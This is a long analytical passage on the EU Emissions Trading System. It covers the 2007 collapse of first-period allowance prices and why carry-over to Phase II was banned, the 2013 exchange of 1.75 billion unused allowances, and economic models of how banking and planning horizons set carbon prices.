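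Part of the €20 may have been the risk premium that Daskalakis found in such contracts. During Phase I, the December 2008 contract cost on average €4.96 (about 22% of the futures price) more than an allowance was worth when the contract expired. But the contract expired only once, so the figure also includes the effect of any bad news that reached the market before then. Even if the whole 22% was a premium, traders in autumn 2007 still expected a 2008 allowance to be worth over €15.

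Firms found a few ways to move emissions from the second period into the first, where surplus allowances could cover them. According to Ellerman and Joskow, some made carbon-intensive goods in late 2007 and stored them for sale in 2008. Hydroelectric operators saved water for January, which left more of December's electricity to fossil fuels. These shifts used up little of the surplus, as the first-period price of a few cents shows.

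### The Ellerman–Parsons ratio

The two futures prices together give a running estimate of how likely traders thought a shortage was, through the ratio that Ellerman and Parsons devised in 2006. A first-period allowance would end up worth nothing if there was a surplus, and the €40 penalty plus the price of a second-period allowance if there was a shortage. With p as the probability of a shortage, P₁ as the first-period price and P₂ as the second-period price:

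P₁ = p × (P₂ + 40) + (1 − p) × 0

p = P₁ / (P₂ + 40)

If a first-period allowance costs €12 and a second-period allowance costs €18, the market's implied probability of a shortage is 12 ÷ (18 + 40), or about 21%.

This reading assumes that the first-period price ends at one of the two extremes, that interest is small enough to ignore, and that traders are indifferent to risk. If power companies paid extra for first-period allowances as insurance against a shortage, the true probability was lower than the ratio.

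The December 2008 price must also be a fair measure of what a missing tonne would cost. If 22% of that price was a risk premium, the €18 in the example implies an expected price of about €14. The ratio then rises only from 21% to 22%, because the fixed €40 makes up most of the denominator. However, a boom that caused a shortage in 2007 would probably have raised the second-period price as well. If a shortage would have raised it to €24, the probability in the example drops from 21% to 19%.

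With rounded prices from the sources above, the ratio moved as follows:

| Date | First-period price | December 2008 price | Implied probability of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2006 | €30 | €30 | 43% |
| After the fall | €15 | €20 | 25% |
| Autumn 2007 | €0.10 | €20 | 0.2% |

A trader certain of a shortage should have been willing to pay up to €70. Even the price of €30, which the editorial called too low, therefore implied a probability of shortage below one half.

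The ratio also helps to explain why the first-period price fell further than the second-period price in April 2006. If the probability of a shortage had stayed at 43% while the second-period price dropped from €30 to €20, a first-period allowance would have fallen to about €26. The lower probability accounted for the other €11 of the fall. The second-period price hardly moved after September 2006, so nearly all of the first-period price's slide to zero came from the falling probability of a shortage.

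Ellerman had described this process in his December 2005 presentation. Weather, fuel prices and economic growth would shift the expected price, and uncertainty about the price would shrink as the end of 2007 approached. A surplus of a few per cent leaves some chance of a shortage when a year remains, but almost none when only a month remains.

### The 378 million allowances left over

Ellerman and Trotignon drew up the final accounts from the EU's central registry in May 2008:

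| Allowances, 2005–2007 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Surrendered in the country that issued them | 5,791 |
| Surrendered in another country | 354 |
| Total surrendered | 6,145 |
| Presumed issued but never surrendered | 378 |
| Total authorized | 6,523 |

The surplus was 378 million allowances, or 5.8% of the total. Over the three years, some installations were short by a combined 650 million allowances and others had 808 million to spare, which left a net surplus of 158 million. The other 220 million came from the reserves for new plants and auctions. Ellerman and Trotignon assume that governments issued these reserves in full, so 378 million is an upper estimate of the surplus that firms held.

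Firms did not hold all of it, because Germany took back about 70 million allowances from installations that had emitted less than 60% of their free allocation. The European Commission had objected to this rule because it changed allocations after they had been made, but Germany won in court in November 2007. Firms and traders therefore held at most 308 million.

The rest came from every country in the EU. Countries with a surplus wasted a larger share of their allowances than countries with a deficit, but even the United Kingdom, the largest importer, let some expire. British emissions exceeded the country's allowances by 10.4%, but British plants imported allowances equal to 15.9% of that allocation. The difference, 5.5% of British allowances, expired unused at some plants while others bought allowances abroad.

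The registry's public data did not show who held each unused allowance, so Ellerman and Trotignon had to infer why holders had not sold. They think many allowances never left the accounts of the plants that received them. A plant that was short had to act by 30 April each year or pay a penalty, but a plant with a surplus could do nothing and still comply. Many plants with a surplus had saved allowances in 2005 and 2006, on purpose or not, and by the time they were sure they would not need them, the price was too low to make selling worth the trouble.

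Some operators seem never to have considered selling. Malta's two installations took no part in cross-border trade. Elsewhere, 38 installations surrendered exactly as many allowances as they had received, even though they had emitted less, giving away 322,000 allowances.

Other allowances had been transferred to another holder before they expired. Ellerman and Trotignon estimate from Hungarian registry data that about 240,000 Hungarian allowances expired abroad, while 850,000 from other countries expired in Hungary.

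At €20.18, the average price up to April 2006, the 378 million allowances would have been worth €7.6 billion. Their holders could never have collected that sum, since the price was that high partly because they were not selling. If they had all tried to sell, the price would have fallen months before the emissions figures appeared.

### Statistical tests of the ban

The price gap shows the effect of expiry at the end of the period. In a 2007 working paper, Alberola and Chevallier examined whether the ban on carry-over also affected first-period prices from day to day. They used daily spot prices from the Paris exchange Powernext, from 1 July 2005 to 31 May 2007. Using a statistical procedure, they identified 20 April 2006, just before the collapse, as the date when the behaviour of the price changed. They then analysed the whole sample and the periods before and after the break, leaving out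 the two turbulent months that followed it.

They explained each day's percentage change in price with several variables. One was the interest rate multiplied by the allowance price, to test Hotelling's rule that the price should rise at the rate of interest. Others were the return on European shares, the Ellerman–Parsons ratio, markers for unusually large price changes, and two markers for the dates of the French and Polish letters to and from the Commission. In a second round they added oil prices, gas prices and temperature.

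The main coefficients from the first round were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Whole sample | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading days | 492 | 208 | 241 |
| Interest term | −0.003 (0.015) | −0.001 (0.005) | −0.190 (0.151) |
| Ellerman–Parsons ratio | 0.091 (0.032) | 0.039 (0.032) | 0.134 (0.059) |
| French dates | 0.022 (0.011) | – | 0.031 (0.011) |
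| Share of variation explained | 19% | 12% | 26% |

Alberola and Chevallier reject Hotelling's rule in all three samples because the interest coefficient is far from 1. The ratio has no significant effect before the break but a clear effect after it. They see this as a sign that traders learned to follow the expected shortage once they had reliable data. The French dates are significant and the Polish dates are not. These results held when they added the energy variables. Gas prices had a significant effect in the whole sample and before the break, oil prices had one after it, and temperature had none in any sample.

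The rejection of Hotelling's rule is weaker evidence against the ban than it looks. Firms could bank and borrow freely between 2005 and 2007, so the rule should have held for the price that traders expected within the period. Actual prices could still depart from it, because the sample contains one very large surprise. If traders think an allowance has a 43% chance of being worth €70 and it turns out to be worth nothing, the price has to fall, even in a market that works well. It is also doubtful that 1 is the right value to test against, because a percentage change in price should equal the interest rate itself, not the rate multiplied by the price.

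The result for the ratio comes partly from how the ratio is constructed. Its numerator is the December 2007 futures price, which moved almost exactly with the spot price that the ratio is supposed to explain. As the price approaches zero, a fall of a few cents becomes a larger percentage change, while the ratio shrinks. The ratio and the percentage price changes would therefore have moved together in late 2006 and early 2007 even if traders had ignored the probability of a shortage.

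The French coefficient is positive, which is puzzling because news that allowances would expire should have pushed the price down. If the variable marks the days of the letters, as Alberola and Chevallier's description suggests, a positive coefficient means that the price rose more, or fell less, on those days. They nevertheless take it as evidence that the French decision contributed to the price decline.

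The findings on Poland also changed between versions. In the version that Alberola and Chevallier published in 2009, the French and Polish decisions both help to explain the low first-period prices. A result that appears in only one version is hard to rely on, particularly when it comes from a handful of dates. The 2009 article's more solid finding is that after the ban took effect, the futures price for second-period delivery no longer equalled the spot price plus interest. This agrees with Daskalakis's comparison of contracts and doesn't depend on the dates of letters.

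*Banking and Borrowing in the EU ETS* (Chevallier and Alberola, 2009), another version of the work, again tests Hotelling's rule and finds a significant link between price changes and the ratio. It concludes that the ban undermined the market's ability to give an efficient price signal. The price gap supports that conclusion better than the daily regressions do.

### Oversupply and expiry

Many observers at the time blamed governments for issuing too many allowances. Ellerman and Joskow report that the caps were at most one or two percentage points below the emissions governments expected without any policy, while weather and economic growth can move emissions by 5–10%. With so little margin, a surplus was a serious possibility even if the forecasts were honest.

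Some of the surplus came from real cuts in emissions. Ellerman and Buchner estimated these at 50–100 million tonnes in each of 2005 and 2006. Delarue and colleagues simulated the European power system with actual fuel prices and found cuts of 88 million tonnes in 2005 and 59 million in 2006 in the power sector alone, with the largest in Germany. Ifri's editorial argues instead that allowances were never expensive enough to make companies switch from coal to gas. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a price too low to justify switching between a typical pair of plants can still justify switching from an old coal plant to an efficient gas plant that is standing idle.

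But even at the highest of these estimates, 200 million tonnes over the two years, cuts don't account for 178 million of the 378 million allowances. Without any cuts, the first period would probably still have ended in surplus and the price would still have fallen to zero.

A surplus does not normally bring a price to zero. Traders in the American sulphur market had a similar surprise in 1995. Allowances there started at about $130, roughly half of what analysts had expected, and after the first emissions reports the price fell by almost half, to a low of $70 in early 1996. Utilities could keep those allowances for the stricter years after 2000, so they still had a reason to buy them. In Europe, the December 2008 contract similarly lost a third of its value on the news and then stayed near €20.

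European allowances became cheaper in April 2006 because there were too many of them, and they eventually became worthless because they expired at the end of the trading period. Expiry could just as easily have driven the price up. The surplus was 5.8% of the cap, well within the range by which emissions vary. If emissions had been 7% higher, there would have been a small shortage, and the last buyers would have faced a price of up to €60.

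Ifri's editorial blames the length of the period, arguing that three years were too short for prices to reflect the cost of cutting emissions. This is largely the same point, since the short period did so much damage only because allowances could not be carried into the next one. The American market also issued allowances year by year, but its participants could plan over decades.

### What carry-over would have changed

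If every government had allowed carry-over, the first-period price would have stopped falling in late April 2006 at a little under €20 instead of €15, and it would have stayed near the second-period price through 2007.

Carry-over would not have prevented the earlier peak. Before April 2006, first-period allowances had at times been more expensive than second-period ones, and only borrowing allowances from 2008 could have closed that gap. Carry-over would not have made the market calm either. In the second quarter of 2006, annualized volatility was 161% for first-period prices and 91% for second-period prices. In every other quarter the two were similar, and neither exceeded 62%.

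Firms would also have had a reason to keep cutting emissions in 2007. They had cut perhaps 50–100 million tonnes a year when allowances were expensive. Similar cuts in 2007 would have added to the stock carried forward, so more allowances than the actual surplus could have reached Phase II.

That surplus of 378 million allowances would have lowered the second-period price, because the price depends on how much firms have to cut. For the 25 countries that had been in the system from the start, the Phase II cap was about 1,880 million tonnes a year. This was 132 million tonnes a year below 2005 emissions, or 659 million over the five years. The surplus would have covered 57% of that gap, or 47% without the 70 million allowances that Germany took back, although it would have raised the five-year cap of 9,400 million tonnes by only 4%. The second-period price would therefore have been below €20,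 and the first-period price with it.

It is hard to say how far the price would have fallen. Firms could also use credits from projects abroad, up to about 13% of the Phase II allocation. If the old allowances had mainly replaced these credits, firms would still have cut their own emissions almost as much, and the price would have fallen less.

Carry-over would not have enlarged the cap. Ellerman and Joskow note that the Commission's rules for reviewing the 2008–2012 plans required governments to deduct any carried-over allowances from their second-period totals. With full carry-over, the second period would still have had 9,400 million allowances, their price would have stayed close to €20, and first-period allowances would have been worth nearly as much. The firms and governments due to receive second-period allowances would have had 4% fewer to share out, while plants that had received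 too many in 2005 would have kept the benefit.

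## How unused allowances passed from 2012 into 2013

When the second trading period ended, firms and traders held 1,749,540,826 unused allowances, more than four times as many as had expired in 2008. In 2013 the EU's central registry deleted each old allowance and put a new one, valid for 2013–2020, in the same account, so holders lost none. Allowances still traded at several euros, although the surplus was far larger than the one that had cut the price to a few cents in 2007.

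### The exchange

The 2003 directive already required governments to replace leftover allowances at every change of period after the first. When the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 13 in 2009, they kept that requirement and set eight-year periods starting on 1 January 2013. Four months into each period, the authorities had to cancel any expired allowances that nobody had surrendered, and member states had to issue replacements to the holders.

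Traders therefore knew years ahead that a Phase II allowance would turn into a Phase III one. *A Reminder of the EU-ETS Rules on Banking for EUAs & CERs/ERUs*, a Deutsche Bank research note (Lewis and Curien, 2010), argued that because firms could carry allowances forward, Phase II prices should already reflect the shortage the market then expected in Phase III.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 389/2013* (2013) sets out the detailed procedure. Its Article 116(4) rewrote Article 57, "Banking between periods", of an older registry regulation, No 920/2010. Operators first surrendered allowances for their 2012 emissions, by 30 April 2013. The registry then settled accounts between countries through "clearing transactions". Within ten working days of finishing these, it deleted the 2008–2012 allowances left in user accounts and issued an equal number for 2013–2020 to the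 same accounts. It handled aviation allowances separately, replacing leftover ones with new aviation allowances.

Holders did not have to apply for new allowances. A steelmaker with 1 million left after the April deadline automatically received 1 million new ones. The article set no ceiling and did not require proof that the holder had cut emissions, which France and Poland had planned to require in 2005. Owners who ignored their accounts in 2013 kept everything in them, unlike the inattentive owners who had let first-period allowances expire.

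The Commission adopted the regulation on 2 May 2013, two days after the surrender deadline. The late adoption put nobody's allowances at risk, because the directive gave holders the right to replacements.

The Kyoto Protocol was a much smaller obstacle than it had been in 2007. Unlike first-period allowances, those for 2008–2012 were backed by assigned amount units (AAUs). Two recitals of Regulation 920/2010, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, describe the arrangement. Each country kept a deposit of AAUs equal to the allowances it had issued, and clearing at the end of the period moved AAUs between countries to match the allowances firms had traded across borders.

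After clearing, the 2013 regulation lowered each country's required deposit by the number of allowances its operators had surrendered, adjusted for the cross-border settlement. Across the EU, the units that had to stay on deposit therefore roughly matched the unused allowances. Governments could not control how many allowances holders would bank, and the recitals warn of serious difficulties if a future international agreement limited the carry-over of AAUs.

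The replacements came on top of the new period's cap. The European Commission's *Annex to the Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2015) counts banked allowances as a separate source of supply, next to auctions and free allocation. Governments set the yearly auction volume at the cap minus free allocation, without subtracting banked allowances. In 2008, by contrast, a government would have had to deduct any carried-over allowances from its new total. Firms had left 1.75 billion allowances unused before 2013 and could therefore emit that many tonnes more in 2013–2020 than the caps for those years allowed.

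### From eight years to indefinite validity

Under the 2009 wording, the registry would have had to repeat the exchange in spring 2021. *Directive (EU) 2018/410*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 14 March 2018, removed the need for this by making allowances issued from 1 January 2013 onwards valid indefinitely. These include the replacements that the registry issued in 2013, so a firm that received an allowance in 2008 and never used it could use its replacement to cover a tonne emitted in 2035.

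Allowances issued from 2021 onwards carry a mark showing the ten-year period of their issue. The European Parliament and Council made them valid for emissions from the first year of that period. The rule works in one direction only:

| Allowance issued in | Covers 2020 emissions | Covers 2021 emissions | Covers 2031 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2021–2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
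| 2031–2040 | No | No | Yes |

The restriction mattered mainly in early 2021, when firms had to account for their 2020 emissions. In other years a firm that was short could borrow from its new allocation, but that spring it could not. Older allowances were more useful than newer ones because they covered 2020 emissions as well as everything the newer ones covered. They could have become more expensive if they had been scarce, but so many had been banked that this was unlikely.

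Most holders don't see the mark, and it makes no difference to them. Under a later registry regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, account holders see it only when they need to tell one period's allowances from another's, as at the change from Phase III to Phase IV.

The 2018 change also removed the legal step that governments had used to stop carry-over in 2007. An allowance that is valid indefinitely passes into the next period without a government decision.

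### The size of the surplus

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) for a later reform defines the surplus as the allowances available for compliance up to a given date, minus those that firms have used. Firms could also surrender international credits, which they earned or bought from emission-cutting projects abroad. These credits enlarge the surplus because a firm that surrenders a credit for one tonne keeps the allowance it would otherwise have surrendered.

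The European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012) gives the figures for the first four years of Phase II. The last column adds up the yearly differences:

| Million | Allowances issued and credits used | Emissions (tonnes) | Difference | Running surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,076 | 2,100 | −24 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,105 | 1,860 | 244 | 220 |
| 2010 | 2,204 | 1,919 | 285 | 505 |
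| 2011 | 2,336 | 1,886 | 450 | 955 |

The recession cut emissions while the supply of allowances stayed fixed and the use of credits grew. Without the 549 million credits that firms used in these four years, the surplus would have been 406 million.

The surplus then doubled within a year. In May 2013, the European Commission's news release *EU ETS* (2013) put it at almost two billion allowances at the end of 2012. This exceeds the 1.75 billion allowances that the registry exchanged because it includes Phase III allowances already on the market. Governments had auctioned about 90 million of these early, and the European Investment Bank was selling others to fund NER 300, a programme for carbon capture and new renewable technologies. During 2013 the surplus passed 2.1 billion.

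According to the Commission's figures, firms had used or exchanged 1,445 million credits by the end of April 2015, of which 387 million belonged to Phase III. The remaining 1,058 million belonged to Phase II and account for about 60% of the 1,750 million allowances carried over. If emissions had stayed the same without these credits, firms would have carried over 692 million allowances. The total would probably have been higher, because allowances would have cost more and firms would have cut emissions further.

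An early estimate, in *The EU ETS as bellwether of a flawed European Internal Energy Market* (2013) by the French climate research institute I4CE, put the Phase II excess lower, at 1,425 million, including 1,059 million credits. I4CE and the Commission agree almost exactly on the credits, so they must differ over the allowances. The Commission's total is safer to use because it is the final number of Phase II allowances that were replaced with Phase III ones.

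Firms used about 82 million credits in 2008 and more than 500 million in 2012. In early 2011 the EU decided that, from May 2013, firms could no longer use credits from certain industrial gas projects. This caused part of the increase, because firms that held these credits had a strong reason to surrender them before then and save their allowances, which would keep their value.

Suppose a firm has 100 allowances and 10 of these credits, and emits 100 tonnes in 2012. If it surrenders 100 allowances, its credits become useless a few weeks later. If it surrenders 90 allowances and the 10 credits, it carries 10 allowances into Phase III. Because the EU had set an end date only for the credits, firms could in effect save an expiring credit by surrendering it and keeping an allowance instead. The only limit was each firm's quota of credits.

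Other credits could also pass into the new period, but on stricter terms than allowances. Lewis and Curien explain that an operator could swap credits from 2008–2012 for Phase III allowances only up to its unused Phase II quota plus any additional quota for Phase III. After 31 March 2015, the EU no longer accepted credits for reductions made in those years.

### The endings of 2007 and 2012 compared

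The table compares how the two phases ended. It compares each surplus with a year's cap, using the average number of allowances authorized or issued per year, which was 2,174 million in Phase I and 2,043 million in 2008–2011.

| | End of Phase I | End of Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Unused allowances, each for one tonne | 378 million | 1,750 million |
| Share of a year's cap | 17% | About 85% |
| Emissions they could have covered, at the last year's rate | 2 months | 11 months |
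| Treatment | Expired | Exchanged one for one |
| Price | About €0.10 in autumn 2007 | Under €10 from late 2011, €4–5 in August 2013 |
| Value of the unused allowances at that price | About €38 million | €7–8.7 billion at the August 2013 price |

I4CE's *Reduction in free allowances for phase 3 of the EU ETS* (2013) gives the August 2013 price. Holders had received the same kind of allowance in the exchange, so this price shows what a carried-over allowance was worth a few months later.

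The price was higher when the surplus was larger, so the number of spare allowances cannot explain the difference in price. The economy cannot explain it either. *One billion tonnes of CO2 saved* (CDC Climat Research, 2013) reports that emissions rose by 2.1% during Phase I, excluding Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, and fell by about 12% between 2008 and 2012. Demand for allowances was therefore growing before the price collapsed in 2007 and shrinking before 2012, when the price did not collapse.

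Some other changes also supported the price in 2012. From 2013 a single EU cap replaced the national ones and fell by 1.74% a year, with no end date, so traders could expect allowances to become scarcer. Most power companies were about to lose their free allowances and would have to buy all they needed. In November 2012 the Commission proposed postponing some auctions, which gave holders a reason to wait. The price at the end of 2012 therefore partly reflected bets on political intervention. Nobody could have made such a bet on first-period allowances in late 2007, because every government had refused to exchange them for second-period ones.

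All these influences depended on carry-over, however. A tighter cap in 2015 or a postponed auction in 2014 can raise the price of a 2012 allowance only if its holder can use it in those years. Phase I was also followed by a tighter cap, but holders could not use Phase I allowances in Phase II.

If Phase II allowances had instead expired in April 2013, firms would have had less reason to buy credits, so the surplus would have been smaller. But even after subtracting every credit, 692 million allowances remain, equal to 37% of 2012 emissions. The largest yearly change in emissions during Phase II was a fall of about 11% in 2009. A cold winter or an economic recovery could not have used up such a surplus in the few months before expiry, and the price would almost certainly have fallen to zero, as it did in 2007.

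Carry-over therefore explains why the price stayed above zero, but not why it was €4–5 in August 2013. The level depended on what price traders expected later and the annual return they wanted for holding allowances. A trader who expected a price of €10 at the end of 2020 and wanted 8% a year would have paid up to €5.40 at the end of 2012, or up to €6.77 if they wanted 5%.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the autumn 2007 price gap between first-period and second-period allowances, because so much else had changed by 2012.

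### Who held the carried-over allowances

The Commission gives one total for banked allowances across all accounts, without separating power companies, factories and banks. The evidence on each group's share comes from free allocations, company estimates and how electricity companies trade.

Manufacturers received many of the spare allowances. Governments had based free allocations on pre-recession expectations, and steel and cement output then fell sharply. *Interesting Lessons from the EU Cap and Trade Scheme*, an article on the American environmental law blog Legal Planet, reports an analysis of the 2009 data by Sandbag, a British campaign group. The analysis found that steel and cement firms had about 30% more allowances than they used that year. Power companies were still short, even though their emissions had fallen by 8%.

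Sandbag also listed the companies with the largest surpluses, again mostly steel and cement firms. It projected that they could share a surplus worth €3.2 billion by 2012, according to Inside Climate News' *EU Urged to Claw Back Surplus Carbon Trading Permits*. At €12 an allowance, roughly the price Legal Planet gives for the time, the surplus would be about 270 million allowances, or 15% of the number later exchanged.

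For Germany, Öko-Institut (2010), an environmental research institute, estimated what companies could earn from the surplus free allowances they received for 2005–2012:

| Company | Estimated value of surplus allowances |
|---|---|
| ThyssenKrupp | €384 million |
| Salzgitter | €243 million |
| BASF | €104 million |
| Heidelberg Cement | €43 million |

These estimates measure what companies received beyond their needs, not what they still owned at the end of 2012. They also include first-period allowances, which expired if unsold. Many later allowances were also sold. Sandbag's *Carbon Fatcat Companies in Greece* (2016) describes manufacturers as either selling their surplus, mostly to power companies, or keeping it for later.

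Some firms kept their unused allowances. According to the Commission's 2014 assessment, a firm that received its allowances free has little incentive to sell them when falling demand has lowered the price, and may prefer to bank them for a later period. Firms that kept theirs in 2007 had lost the allowances' whole value.

Power companies had a different reason to hold allowances. They often sell electricity months or years before generating it, and they buy the allowances when they make the sale. Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes a year and has sold 80% of next year's output, 50% of the following year's and 20% of the third year's. It then needs 15 million allowances in advance, one and a half years' worth, even if it has no view on future prices.

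The change of period increased this demand because power companies, which had received many of their allowances free until 2012, had to buy them from 2013. Eight countries, including Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic, could still give electricity producers some free allowances in return for investment. They requested 133 million for 2013, equal to about 7% of that year's emissions from all power stations and factories in the system. Governments auctioned some Phase III allowances early, in 2012, because power companies were already selling electricity for 2013 and later. Carry-over meant that a power company could also buy a steelmaker's spare Phase II allowances to cover emissions from that electricity.

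Banks and other traders often stood between the two. A bank could buy an allowance for €4.50 in August 2013 and simultaneously agree to deliver it to a power company in December 2015 for €5, earning about 4.6% a year without any carbon price risk. The allowance would stay in the bank's account until delivery, although the power company had already arranged to buy it. Most trade in allowances consists of futures and similar contracts, so a count of registry accounts would overstate the share of traders and understate that of power companies. *EU Emissions Trading*, a study of the banks' role, cites research by Pana that found the financial sector active when volatility was unusually low or unusually high. That finding concerns trading and does not show how many allowances banks held at the end of 2012.

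These motives matter for judging the surplus because some holders would have wanted to save allowances even without a recession. In *An analysis of allowance banking in the EU ETS*, Ellerman, Valero and Zaklan simulated the EU market with firms that save allowances for a tighter cap, as in Schennach's model of the American sulphur market. They conclude that this behaviour explains at least part of the gap between the cap and actual emissions. The Commission accepted that a market needs some stock of allowances as a buffer, but thought two billion was far more than it needed.

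## What the carried-over surplus did to prices after 2013

Carry-over kept the allowances left over from 2012 from becoming worthless, but their price stayed low through 2017. *A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking* (Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel, 2025) compares the carbon price with the size of the bank of unused allowances in each year. The bank peaked at almost 2.1 billion allowances in 2013, when the price was €4.30. Over the next four years the price stayed between €5 and €8. It then rose to €15.50 in 2018, €24.70 in 2019 and €80.80 in 2022, when the bank still held 1.1 billion allowances, more than a year's supply.

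Firms could carry allowances forward without limit throughout those years, while prices stayed low and fairly steady for five years and then rose fourteenfold. Free carry-over, which is usually defended as a way to steady prices, does so against only some disturbances.

### How a bank absorbs a shock

As in the earlier example, the last tonne cut in a year costs €2 times the number of tonnes cut that year. Firms would emit 100 tonnes a year if emitting were free, the government issues 90 allowances for each of two years, and interest is zero. Firms therefore cut 10 tonnes a year, and the allowance price is €20. Now a slump lowers the 100 tonnes to 95, and everyone knows how long the slump will last.

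The effect on the price depends on the kind of rule. The government could charge a fixed €20 per tonne and let emissions vary, or set a yearly cap without banking, or set a cap and let firms bank. Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012), whose work Dubois and colleagues cite, compared rules of these kinds in *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities*. In the example, the prices in years one and two are:

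| Rule | Slump in year one only | Slump in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per tonne | €20 and €20 | €20 and €20 |
| Yearly cap, no banking | €10 and €20 | €10 and €10 |
| Yearly cap with banking | €15 and €15 | €10 and €10 |

If the slump lasts one year, firms that can bank save 2.5 allowances for the recovery, and the price falls half as much as it would without banking. If they could spread the saving over ten years, the price would fall only to €19. If the slump is permanent, there is no recovery to save for, and banking makes no difference. Banking also helps less with a boom. If uncontrolled emissions rise to 105 tonnes in year one and the bank is empty, the price rises to €30, because firms cannot borrow allowances from later years.

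Much of what happened after 2008 belongs in the right-hand column. Kollenberg and Taschini (2016), in *Dynamic supply adjustment and banking under uncertainty*, report that observers often attribute the surplus to the financial crisis and to support for renewable energy. Both can have lasting effects, because a closed blast furnace seldom reopens and a wind farm replaces coal for decades.

Dubois and colleagues tried to measure how much banking steadied the European market. They built a model of the whole economy, in which firms buy allowances, bank them or pay to cut emissions, and fitted it to monthly data on output, emissions and the carbon price from June 2009 to December 2019. In the fitted model, the fluctuations of those years come from changes in productivity, in the cost of cutting emissions and in the supply of allowances. They estimate that a change in the cost of cutting emissions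 fades by half in about nine months, a change in supply in about eleven months, and a change in productivity in more than five years.

In a version of the model without banking, the same disturbances made the carbon price far more volatile than the actual price, and output growth swung about four times as much as in the data. The simulated carbon price was negative at several points.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is not. The version without banking forces emissions to equal the supply of allowances every month. When the price is negative, the regulator pays firms to emit up to the cap. In a real market, firms would let spare allowances expire and the price would stop at zero. Real firms could also move allowances freely between months and years, even during Phase I. The comparison therefore overstates what firms would lose under a ban that applied only between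 trading periods.

### The price of distant scarcity

European allowances traded above zero only because of expectations about the future, as *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* points out. The value of an allowance today depends on its later price, the return that holders want, and how long they expect the surplus to last.

*Current surplus in the EU ETS* (Hermann, Öko-Institut, 2013) plots this relationship for expected prices of €20 to €30 and discount rates of 7.5% to 12.5%. If traders in 2013 expected a price of €20 when the surplus ended, a price of €4.50 implies that they expected the surplus to last about 13 years at a discount rate of 12.5%, 16 years at 10%, 21 years at 7.5% and 50 years at 3%.

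The last figure is hard to explain, because futures contracts suggested a rate of about 3%, yet nobody thought the surplus would last until 2063. Either allowance holders wanted a return much higher than 3%, or they gave little weight to scarcity many years ahead, or they doubted that it would come.

### When power companies have enough

Power companies wanted a large part of the surplus to hedge their advance sales of electricity. In *Banking of Surplus Emissions Allowances*, Neuhoff, Schopp and colleagues (2012) expected the surplus to reach 2.7 billion allowances by 2013 or 2014, well beyond what power companies needed for this hedging. Speculators would have to hold the rest, and they buy only if they expect a high return.

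In *The Role of Hedging in Carbon Markets*, Neuhoff and Schopp (2013) calculated from company reports that European generators sold 84% of the coming year's output in advance, 46% of the following year's and 20% of the third year's. They also interviewed 13 generators about how far they would depart from their usual hedging. A company has some freedom to do this because it can match its advance sales to its nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which need no allowances, or to its coal and gas plants, which do.

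Neuhoff and Schopp assume that a company incurs an internal cost of €1 a tonne for each 10% shift in its hedging. On that assumption, the power sector would hold about 1.1 billion allowances if it expected no return on them, and about 1.7 billion if it expected 10% a year.

According to Neuhoff and colleagues, banks do not add to this demand, because they buy allowances only to sell them forward. They accept a return of 3–5% a year for doing so. Once the power companies have bought enough, whoever holds the remaining allowances has to bear the risk that the price will fall, and wants a return of 10–15% a year.

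If everyone expects a price of €20 in seven years, an investor who wants a return of 5% a year will pay €14.21 today, and one who wants 15% will pay €7.52. The price nearly halves even though expectations haven't changed. In Neuhoff and Schopp's market model, the gap between today's price and the later one widens as the surplus grows from 1 billion to 2.2 billion allowances. A later version of this approach, *Modelling a Market Stability Reserve in Carbon Markets* (Schopp, Acworth and colleagues, 2015), concludes that a surplus this large can move the market off the efficient path, with firms cutting emissions too little early on.

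This account fits 2012 and 2013 well. The surplus peaked at 2.1 billion instead of 2.7 billion, but that was still above the 1.7 billion that power companies might have held. It fits later years less well. The EU postponed the auction of 900 million allowances between 2014 and 2016, and Bocklet and colleagues put the bank at 1,645 million in 2017, back inside the range, when the price was €5.80. Since the bank was near the top of the range, holders would still have wanted close to 10%, so a full recovery was unlikely. But the hedging figures don't explain why the price almost tripled the year after.

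### How far ahead firms plan

Firms may also ignore years beyond a certain date. Quemin and Trotignon (2021), in *Emissions trading with rolling horizons*, model firms that plan for a fixed number of years, carry out only the first year, then make a new plan with better forecasts. Companies commonly plan production and supplies this way because long-range forecasts are expensive and unreliable.

An example with roughly European numbers shows how much firms' planning horizon matters. Suppose firms hold a bank of 2,000 million allowances and would need 1,800 million a year without a carbon price. The cap starts at 1,800 million and falls by 38 million a year, about the Phase III rate. Firms are 38 million short in the first year of cuts and 76 million short in the second. Over nine years the shortfalls add up to 1,710 million, which is less than the bank. A firm that plans nine years ahead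 therefore sees no scarcity and will pay nothing for an allowance.

The shortfalls total 2,964 million over twelve years, so firms have to cut 964 million tonnes, or 80 million a year. Over thirty years the shortfalls total 17,670 million, and firms have to cut 522 million tonnes a year. With the straight-line costs of the earlier examples and no interest, the price is six and a half times as high if firms look thirty years ahead as it is if they look twelve. The allowances, caps and carry-over rule are the same in all these cases. Quemin and Trotignon note that the price could also be zero in their own model, but not if firms look ahead without limit.

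In a 2019 working paper, Quemin and Trotignon estimated firms' horizon from the European bank of allowances between 2008 and 2017. They assumed that all firms share one horizon and one discount rate, that marginal costs rise in a straight line, and that emissions would fall to zero by the end of the century even without a cap. If firms look ahead to the end of the system, a discount rate of about 7% reproduces the bank to within about 50 million tonnes a year. If firms discount at 3%, a horizon of about twelve years fits equally well. Raising or lowering that 3% rate by two percentage points changes the estimated horizon by only about two years.

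The size of the bank therefore cannot show which description is right, but price changes can help. The model reproduces the size and direction of yearly price changes about twice as well with a twelve-year horizon as with an unlimited one. Quemin and Trotignon reached a similar result when they added 2018 to the data, and Quemin (2020), in *Using Supply-Side Policies to Raise Ambition*, found that rolling horizons also account for that year's price jump.

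### Doubts about later caps

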